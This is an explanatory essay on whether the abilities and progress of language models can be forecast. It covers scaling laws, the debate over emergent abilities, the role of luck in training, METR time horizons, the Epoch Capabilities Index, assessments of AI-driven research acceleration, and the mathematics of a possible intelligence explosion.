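Chess programs improved steadily for decades, but chess is a single ability that programmers worked on directly. A language model picks up thousands of abilities from one training process, and nobody chooses most of them. Developers can use scaling laws to forecast a model's average error, or loss, before they train it. Since 2022, researchers have disputed whether anyone can also forecast particular abilities, such as arithmetic.

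### Predicting the average error

For each token (a word or part of one), a model's error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The error is 0 if that probability was 100 percent and about 0.7 if it was 50 percent.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their losses:

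*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens it reads during training. *E* is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can be certain what a writer will put next. The other two terms are the extra error from the model's limited size and limited training data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, discovered that the original constants were wrong, because the fitting program had stopped too early. They recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and estimated the constants again:

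*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

We can use this to compare two of DeepMind's models. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and read 300 billion tokens. Training takes roughly 6*ND* operations, so a model a quarter of the size could read over four times as much text for a similar amount of compute. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, was that model. The formula gives:

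- Gopher: 1.8172 + 0.0503 + 0.1321 = 1.9996
- Chinchilla: 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

Chinchilla should therefore be slightly better. Hoffmann and colleagues had reached the same conclusion from their own estimates and trained Chinchilla to test it. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5 percent, more than seven points higher than Gopher.

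The difference in loss looks far too small to explain this. It means that the typical probability the model gave to the right token (the geometric mean) rose from 13.5 to 13.9 percent. The formula correctly identifies the better model, but nobody could have used it to predict that the improvement would add seven points to an exam score.

OpenAI made a forecast across a much larger gap in training compute. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a curve to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this curve to accurately forecast the model's final loss, without any partial results from the run.

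Not every fitted law works over such distances. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) found that Hoffmann's formula described the original data well when they fitted it to all the models. It did noticeably worse when they fitted it only to models trained with less compute and predicted the losses of models that used 50 times as much. Their own formula also accounts for how much text is processed between adjustments to the model. It predicted losses well at up to 1,000 times the compute of the models they fitted it to, although none of the models had more than about two billion parameters.

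A mistaken scaling law can also mislead an industry. In 2020 a group at OpenAI concluded that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers then built models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the mistake to extrapolating from the early stages of unfinished training runs. Hoffmann's advice, to increase model size and text by the same factor, gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. Many developers now train smaller models on more text than this advice implies, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

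### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper collects dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the version with 13 billion parameters did far better. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much training compute to make a similar jump.

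GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers misread this failure, suggesting that the model's design or training method might be the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a model with a broadly similar design, using about eight times as much compute, and it beat chance on the test. Anyone who had extrapolated from the flat trend in GPT-3's scores would have predicted that PaLM would fail too.

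### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability *p*⁵⁰.

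| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all 50 right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |

The accuracy per step rises by only nine points, but the success rate goes from almost zero to more than half. A short test can make the jump look even sharper. A model that succeeds 0.5 percent of the time has about a 60 percent chance of failing every question on a 100-question test, which would make it seem to have no ability.

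Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow, depend on how performance is measured. They had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first.

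*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) gives another reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. A forecaster has to predict how a model will divide its probability among the wrong answers, as well as how much it will give the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30 percent. If the three wrong answers share the rest equally, the right answer ranks first and the model scores a point. But if one wrong answer gets 40 percent, the model scores nothing.

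### When only complete success counts

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, answered that people often want exact success. Someone who asks for the sum of 15 and 23 needs 38 and has little use for 37. Wei also pointed to a test of transcribing the phonetic alphabet, on which even the loss improved abruptly. And he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could predict exact scores from a smooth measure.

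The last objection matters most for forecasting. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) gives the example of an athlete whose jumps get steadily higher, while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises suddenly. A coach who measures the jumps can anticipate that rise. But with a complicated task, we often don't know what the steps are until somebody has completed it. Without knowing the steps, we can use the *p*⁵⁰ calculation to explain a sudden improvement afterwards, but not to predict when one will happen.

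Real work also differs from the calculation because people and models can correct their mistakes. If a model gets 95 percent of steps right and then corrects half of its errors, its effective accuracy is 97.5 percent, and its chance of completing all 50 steps rises from 8 percent to 28 percent. A forecaster who measured only the model's first attempt at each step would miss this improvement.

### Many small skills

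Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a model in which average error falls smoothly even though individual abilities appear suddenly. They assumed that a network either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns the most frequently useful skills first, and that the *k*th most common skill is needed in text with a frequency proportional to *k*^(−(α+1)). The avoidable error left after a network has learned *n* skills is then proportional to *n*^(−α), which is the kind of smooth curve that scaling laws describe.

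Michaud and colleagues tested the idea with 500 puzzles. Each puzzle gave a network a string of ones and zeros and asked whether the number of ones in three positions was odd or even. The positions differed between puzzles, and extra digits identified which puzzle the network had to solve. With α set at 0.4, the first puzzle came up about 630 times as often as the hundredth. As they increased the size of the networks or the amount of training, the networks learned individual puzzles abruptly, but the average error fell smoothly.

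When a network learns the hundredth puzzle, its average error hardly changes. But someone testing only that puzzle would see the network go from guessing to answering almost perfectly. A test that draws on dozens of puzzles would show gradual progress in the same network. Wei's side and Schaeffer's side could therefore both be right about the same model, depending on whether a test needs one skill or many.

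The pattern is less clear in real language models. Michaud and colleagues measured the losses of Pythia, a public series of models, on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at a particular model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on several skills, which is plausible but makes the theory harder to refute. Later work provides some support. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that Kangaslahti and colleagues found breakthroughs hidden by the average when they split a language model's loss by groups of examples.

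Researchers still disagree about the order in which networks learn skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a rival "Domino" model, which predicts that loss falls at the same rate whether a network is trained longer or made larger. This prediction seems to fit published results somewhat better, although the paper doesn't claim that the model fully describes scaling.

### Luck in training

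Developers start training with random numbers in the model and show it text in a random order, so whether it learns a skill depends partly on luck. Most studies of emergence compared only one model of each size, so a lucky run could look like a threshold. Suppose the chance of learning a skill rises steadily across four sizes, from 20 to 40, 60 and 80 percent. Researchers who train one model of each size have a 54 percent chance of seeing a single jump, with failures at every size below it and successes at every size above it.

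In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size, even where the most common result changed abruptly. The groups remained separate under a smooth measure of error, so strict scoring had not created them.

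They found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5. Training a large model from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they randomised its last layers and trained it further. The versions with half a billion parameters split into two groups on MMLU, while those with 1.5 billion all did about as well as guessing or better. But the split mostly reflected whether a model could answer in the required format, a much simpler skill than knowing the subjects.

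In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined ten complete training runs of Pythia at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smallest models never learned it, and others learned it suddenly at very different points in training. All the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned it, and larger models usually did so earlier.

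The jumps coincided with changes in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model draws on. Baherwani and colleagues took a model that had just learned a task and copied the attention patterns of 16 of its parts into its previous saved version. The earlier version could then do most of what the later one did. This is good evidence that learning which words to draw on was the main obstacle, at least in these simple tasks.

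So luck does explain some jumps, although the evidence comes from models far smaller than today's leading systems, and the effect may shrink with size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger models trained with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. The predictions still agreed less on rare words than on common ones, and a rare skill may vary in the same way.

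Sudden abilities can also have predictable causes. An induction head is a part of a model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for how many training updates pass before one appears. Doubling the batch size (the number of text samples per update) reduces that number by about 28 percent, and doubling the length of each sample reduces it by about 34 percent. Researchers could fit this formula because they knew which mechanism to look for, but for most abilities they don't know this.

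### Forecasting a test score

OpenAI had partly answered Wei's challenge before he made it. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI's researchers forecast how often it would solve problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, using results from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected.

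The GPT-4 Technical Report also describes a case in which extending the trend would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, the model has to judge whether a bet was wise, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did much better than any of them.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tested forecasts from smaller models more thoroughly. The team, at Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a simple formula to their scores:

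−ln *Q* = *A*/*C*^α

*Q* is the share of questions the model gets right, adjusted for guessing, and *C* is training compute. If multiplying *C* by ten halves −log *Q*, a model that scores 25 percent will reach 50 percent with ten times the compute, 71 percent with a hundred times and 84 percent with a thousand times.

The formula predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those used to fit it. The average error across twelve tests was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a test of school mathematics problems. That is probably accurate enough for planning a new model.

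However, they ignored scores less than five points above guessing because these were too noisy. OpenAI similarly left out problems that its smaller models never solved. These methods can show how an ability will grow once it is visible, but not when it will first appear.

A forecaster who can't train a series of models can use other people's. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) estimates a general level of ability from the test scores of public models, then relates performance on other tasks to that level. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) also takes into account how much text the user supplies with a question. It reports that formulas fitted to versions of Meta's Llama 2 also worked on other models across a thousandfold range of compute.

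Developers can also wait to make a forecast until training has begun. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learned from public training records to predict a model's later test scores from the early part of its training run. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped formula, and it worked on families of models that were not in its training data. But the developer has to pay for part of the training before getting this forecast.

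### Where the fitted laws fail

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They reanalysed an earlier study of 46 tasks and found only 18 (39 percent) on which scores improved predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, were noisy or showed no trend.

Small changes in a test could also change the result. One research group found that scores on a test of common sense rose and fell as models improved, while another found a clean upward trend on the same test. The groups used different model designs and gave the models different numbers of answers to choose from. On a reading test, one group saw no trend because its models were too similar, but the other group tested a wider range of models and did see one.

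These failures conflict less with the Apple results than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues trained models of every size the same way and used twelve popular tests. Lourie and colleagues used results from other people's models on a broader set of tasks. A company that controls its own training can therefore probably forecast better than an outsider comparing models from different companies.

Most of the tests in this research are also easy by current standards. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that researchers had not tried the earlier methods on graduate-level science or olympiad programming. And a scaling law for loss covers only the original training on text, while later stages can change what a model does without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

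### How far ahead

The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fourfold a year, so we can convert the gaps in these tests into years of growth.

| Forecast | Increase in compute | Years of growth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss (OpenAI) | 10,000 times | 6.6 | Accurate |
| GPT-4's success on most HumanEval problems (OpenAI) | 1,000 times | 5.0 | Accurate for five groups out of six |
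| Loss with a newer formula (Li and Maddison) | up to 1,000 times | 5.0 | Better than Hoffmann's formula |
| Loss with Hoffmann's formula (Li and Maddison) | 50 times | 2.8 | Noticeably worse than on known data |
| Scores on twelve tests (Krajewski and colleagues) | up to 6.7 times | 1.4 | Wrong by 2 points on average |

The conversion exaggerates how far ahead the forecasts were made. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss as the large run began, not six years ahead, using small models trained with the method it had already chosen for GPT-4. Someone forecasting that loss six years earlier would not have known about the transformer. Genewein and colleagues also consider scaling laws highly predictive only over a limited range, and think the growth of compute is easier to forecast than the abilities it will produce.

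A company that doesn't change its method can expect to forecast the loss of its next model, perhaps a year away, closely and its scores on familiar tests to within a few points. Two or three models ahead, the method will probably have changed, and a forecast of particular scores is little better than an informed guess. Forecasts of indices that combine many tests may stay accurate for longer, because irregular results partly cancel out, but they don't show which abilities a model will have.

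Forecasting an ability is hardest before any model shows it, which is also when people most need a warning if the ability is dangerous. Developers can improve their chances of forecasting it by giving partial credit, asking many more questions and testing the separate skills that a task requires. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* cites evidence that language models learn the parts of a task before the whole. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that models gradually develop useful internal features before they suddenly master a task. But researchers have to know which task they are worried about before they can look for such features.

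Even then, the best forecast may be a probability. If seven out of ten small training runs produce a skill, a company can reasonably expect a similar run to have about a 70 percent chance of producing it. But the company will usually train its largest model only once, so it may not know beforehand whether that model will have the skill.

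## Is AI progress speeding up?

Developers can use scaling laws to estimate how good their next model will be if the method stays the same. But researchers keep improving the method, and AI now does part of their work. If that makes them faster, forecasters who extrapolate from earlier years will underestimate progress, which is why the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates much earlier in November 2026. Most arguments about the pace of progress rely on METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

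### The time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt more than a hundred tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. An AI model then tries each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length. The model's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 percent.

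METR gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but this average covers very different tasks. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed another third, and completed the rest only on some attempts.

*Understanding AI* lists time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon therefore doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Opus 4.6. *METR Time Horizons* similarly estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024.

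The latest figures are also the least reliable. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. The plausible range for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that METR first estimated the model's success rate at 80 percent on one-hour tasks and 50 percent on 14-hour tasks. A curve through those two points is so shallow that a success rate five percentage points higher would move the horizon from 14 hours to about 20. In May, METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure any horizon above 16 hours.

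Critics also doubt that the tasks represent real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them contrived and says METR took its human times from a small, biased sample of its peers. If every human time were twice the correct value, the true horizon would be half of METR's figure but would still double just as often. A bias that grew with task length would distort the trend, and METR has the least human data on long tasks.

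In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50 percent is a low bar, because the main problem with these systems is reliability. METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon, which is much shorter but has grown at a similar rate. That growth supports the claim that AI is improving fast, but a system that fails one time in five still isn't ready to work unsupervised.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

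A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. Epoch AI combines benchmarks by assuming that each model has an ability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness α. The model's expected score is then

1/(1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A program searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. Old and new models that were never scored on the same test can still be compared through models in between that were scored on both tests. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

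Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with an ability of 150 scores 50 percent on it. If the best models start at that level and gain 14 points a year, they will score 80 percent after one year, 94 percent after two and over 98 percent after three. The score flattens although ability keeps rising at the same rate, so Epoch AI has to keep adding harder benchmarks. Todd counts 37 benchmarks in the index.

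Epoch AI estimates that AI has progressed by fourteen points a year since late 2024, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI found that progress clearly sped up in 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Developers train these models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

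Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that benchmarks and indexes of AI ability, like other measures of intelligence, do not have equal units. Claims of acceleration depend on equal units because they compare gains at different points on the scale. If a company's best score goes from 100 to 110 one year and to 130 the next, its progress seems to have doubled in speed. On a scale that counted each point above 110 as half a point, its progress would look steady.

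Lewis is right that no single index can settle whether AI progress is speeding up. If the time horizon, which METR measures in hours, also shows a speed-up, the result is harder to attribute to the units of one scale. But both measures rely heavily on tasks that a program can grade, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a speed-up than it seems.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into computers that the company didn't release it to the public. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes the company's internal benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about 153 in early February, and Mythos Preview scored about 161.

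Anthropic's models had previously gained 15.7 points a year, so eight points would have taken about six months at that rate, but only two months had passed. AI Impacts' method subtracts the time that has passed, which puts Mythos Preview about four months ahead of the trend. Anthropic also fitted a line to its scores from Opus 4.6 onwards, and that line's slope of 67.4 points a year puts the model between six and seven months ahead. AI Impacts ignores jumps of less than ten years, but this one attracted attention because it might have been the start of a faster trend.

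The technologist Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale and found Mythos Preview close to the trend. Marcus cites this as a reason for calm. A reader of Todd's article pointed out that Naam's graph used Anthropic's own data, so it was not an independent measurement. The graph mainly added models from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic had been behind those companies, so part of its jump may have been catching up.

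Todd considered several explanations. One data point might be a fluke. Anthropic might have done an unusually large training run, which would bring progress forward but couldn't be repeated every two months. Mythos Preview cost customers about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times larger. The model might also have learned general skills of planning and correcting its own errors, which would help with tasks of any length. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much faster.

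Todd thought the most likely explanation was a fluke or a large training run, and the evidence available that spring supported him. After interviewing the people responsible for the advances, Anthropic attributed the advances to human research rather than help from AI. Nine days after Mythos Preview, it announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend. However, a large run doesn't explain everything. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that Anthropic had used about 10²⁷ operations to train Mythos Preview, roughly in line with the industry's long-term trend in training compute.

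### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff studied the pace of progress inside Anthropic. METR published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to thezvi, who quotes it at length, METR had access to, among other things, test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff.

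METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

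Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's was higher mainly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training three of them between July and October. With these models on the graph, Mythos Preview no longer looks like a single outlier. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, which makes it less likely that a large training run explains the acceleration over the whole year.

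METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If progress has gone from a speed of 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the speed without AI would be 1.2. Dividing 2 by 1.2 gives the 1.7-fold speed-up that the AI Futures Project calculated. METR stressed that the 80 percent was very uncertain, and thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

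Much of the evidence remains secret. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

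The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement, which METR itself said was far from ideal. METR does not take payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. It was also willing to criticise Anthropic, finding that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

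METR said its estimate might be too high, because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been 20 percent faster, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. The estimate might also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen further. METR saw nothing likely to block progress over the next twelve months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation, and it had little confidence in that conclusion.

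### What OpenAI's agents can do alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's AI agents completed real research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

If we draw the kind of curve METR uses through the two points for each month, these figures give a rough time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. That growth is slower than on METR's tasks, and the horizon is far shorter. Two points are very few for such a curve, and OpenAI's researchers may have handed over different tasks in October than in March. The figures understate the improvement if the researchers gave the agents harder work as they came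 to trust them, and overstate it if they learned which tasks to avoid.

Success also varied greatly with the type of work. The agents completed 79 percent of the tasks in monitoring a training run, 35 percent in launching one, and 25 percent in writing the code that runs finished models. People still supplied nearly all the main ideas. According to iXBT, though, some researchers had developed parts of the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one researcher credited the agent with important ideas.

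On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17 percent more than Epoch AI's 14 points a year, though Epoch AI's figure covers a longer period that includes these same months. OpenAI's figures are therefore much weaker evidence of acceleration than METR's figures for Anthropic. Either Anthropic has sped up more than OpenAI, or the different tests and starting dates explain much of the difference.

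### When faster research leads to an explosion

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research, progress will not necessarily keep accelerating. Whether it does depends on whether AI gets better at finding improvements faster than they get harder to find, as in I. J. Good's argument about an intelligence explosion. Economists describe this with *r*, the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

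Suppose AI does all the research and works at a speed proportional to the quality of its software. Total research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) to double the quality, so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But the AI works twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes six months.

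| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 months | 3.1 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 7.2 years | 27 years |

If *r* is 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 55 months, though real limits would stop the process first. If it is 0.7, progress slows even though AI does all the work and keeps getting better at it.

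*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its mathematics with published estimates that put *r* at about 1.39. These estimates come from earlier periods when people did the research, because nobody has yet observed a company in which AI does all of it.

### Does faster work mean faster progress?

The usual argument against expecting an explosion in AI progress is that research depends on experiments as well as researchers. AI companies test ideas by training models, which takes time and computing power no matter how fast engineers write the code.

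Estimates of how much faster researchers have become vary widely. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them twice as productive in February (the median answer), four times as productive with Mythos Preview and twelve times as productive in October. METR considered the October poll very weak evidence. In a 2025 experiment, METR found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, although they believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

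Anthropic's records show that its engineers wrote eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code is as good as the old, AI must have at least doubled researchers' total output, but some colleagues disagree. An outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, made before Mythos Preview, put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.6 times.

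Todd thought that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. If progress is proportional to researchers' output raised to some power, his figures imply a power of about 0.39. In April, Anthropic estimated that its staff would have to become about 40 times as productive to double the pace of progress, which implies a power of only about 0.19.

METR's later finding is consistent with either figure. Progress would speed up 1.7 times if researchers were about four times as productive, using Todd's figure, or about 1.6 times with the twelvefold gain that staff reported, using Anthropic's. So the staff may have exaggerated, or they may have been right but a shortage of computing power kept most of that gain from speeding up progress.

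The exponent on AI labour matters more for future progress than for present progress. If it is 0.39 and computing power doesn't grow, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/*r* − 0.39) times as long as the last. With an *r* of 1.39, each doubling takes about 1.26 times as long, so progress slows down. An explosion would need an *r* above about 2.6. However, better software also lets the same chips run more experiments, and companies keep buying chips. The shortage of computing power is a good reason to doubt that an explosion will start as soon as AI automates research, but it doesn't rule out several years of much faster progress.

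### How hard an explosion is to detect

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Growth rates began to fall within a decade of the forecast, and the date has now passed with the population at about eight billion.

Li and colleagues asked how soon an observer could tell the start of a real explosion from steady exponential growth. In their model, improvements to AI arrive at random moments, and each one multiplies the quality of the software. If *r* is above 1, the improvements arrive faster and faster. If growth is merely exponential, they keep arriving at the same average rate. The number of improvements an observer needs to see is roughly

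*n* = (12*z*²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

Here ℓ is how much each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate, and *z* depends on how sure the observer wants to be. For a 5 percent chance of error, *z* is 1.645.

Under the same published estimates, with software quality initially doubling every four and a half months, ℓ is about 0.019 if each improvement raises quality by 5 percent. The observer then needs about 45 improvements to reach a conclusion. By that time the software would be nine times better, and nine or ten of the roughly 17 months before the explosion would have passed. If each improvement instead doubled the quality, the observer would need about eight improvements, and would reach a conclusion about 17 months into the 19 before the explosion.

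The formula assumes an observer who sees every improvement as it happens and already knows both the normal rate and how quickly an explosion would raise it. In practice, nobody has these advantages. Outsiders see a few model releases a year, with noisy test scores. The three unreleased models in METR's report show how much a few extra data points can change the apparent trend.

Li and colleagues also proved that, in their model, uncertainty about the date of an explosion shrinks only in proportion to the time left. A forecaster who knows all the parameters and expects an explosion in ten months, give or take three months, will later expect it in ten days, give or take three days. A fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it prevents quality from reaching infinity in the model, but growth still becomes faster than exponential if *r* is above 1. Li and colleagues present these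 results as mathematics, not as a forecast.

### Sudden results from steady gains

AI's ability can rise steadily while its results arrive suddenly, as may be happening in mathematics. Li and colleagues describe two of the results OpenAI announced in autumn 2026. In September, one of its models proved that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error.

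If mathematicians had been solving one problem a year from a list of 100 famous ones, and AI then solved 30 of them in six months, those solutions would have taken 30 years at the old rate. Subtracting the six months leaves a jump of 29.5 years, which AI Impacts would call moderate. Mythos Preview, by comparison, was only months ahead on Anthropic's index. The size of the jump depends on the baseline here too. If mathematicians had solved four problems in their best year, 30 solutions at that pace would have taken seven and a half years, and the jump would be seven years, below AI Impacts' ten-year minimum.

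AI could start solving many open mathematical problems within a short time without a sudden jump in its ability. A list of open problems would contain only those that people had tried and failed to solve, since the easier ones would already have been removed. Human ability changes slowly, so the list would have shrunk slowly. Many of the remaining problems might be only a little too hard for people, and an AI that improved steadily past the human level would then become able to solve many of them in a short time.

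Suppose the difficulty of the 100 problems follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 points on the Epoch scale. Suppose also that AI gains 7 points every six months and can solve any problem easier than its own level. If it starts two and a half standard deviations below the average problem, it can solve at most one of the 100. Over the next three half-years, it solves about 6 more problems, then 24, then 38, even though its ability rises by the same amount each time.

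Repeated attempts make the change even sharper. An AI with a 0.01 percent chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt has about a 1 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. If its chance on each attempt rises to 1 percent, its chance of at least one success in a hundred rises to about 63 percent. Making many attempts is practical because a program can check the proofs. Repeated attempts would help much less in a field where each one needs a new laboratory experiment.

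By the same reasoning, the number of famous problems solved each year could fall sharply even if AI keeps improving at the same rate, because once AI has solved the problems just beyond human reach, only much harder ones will be left.
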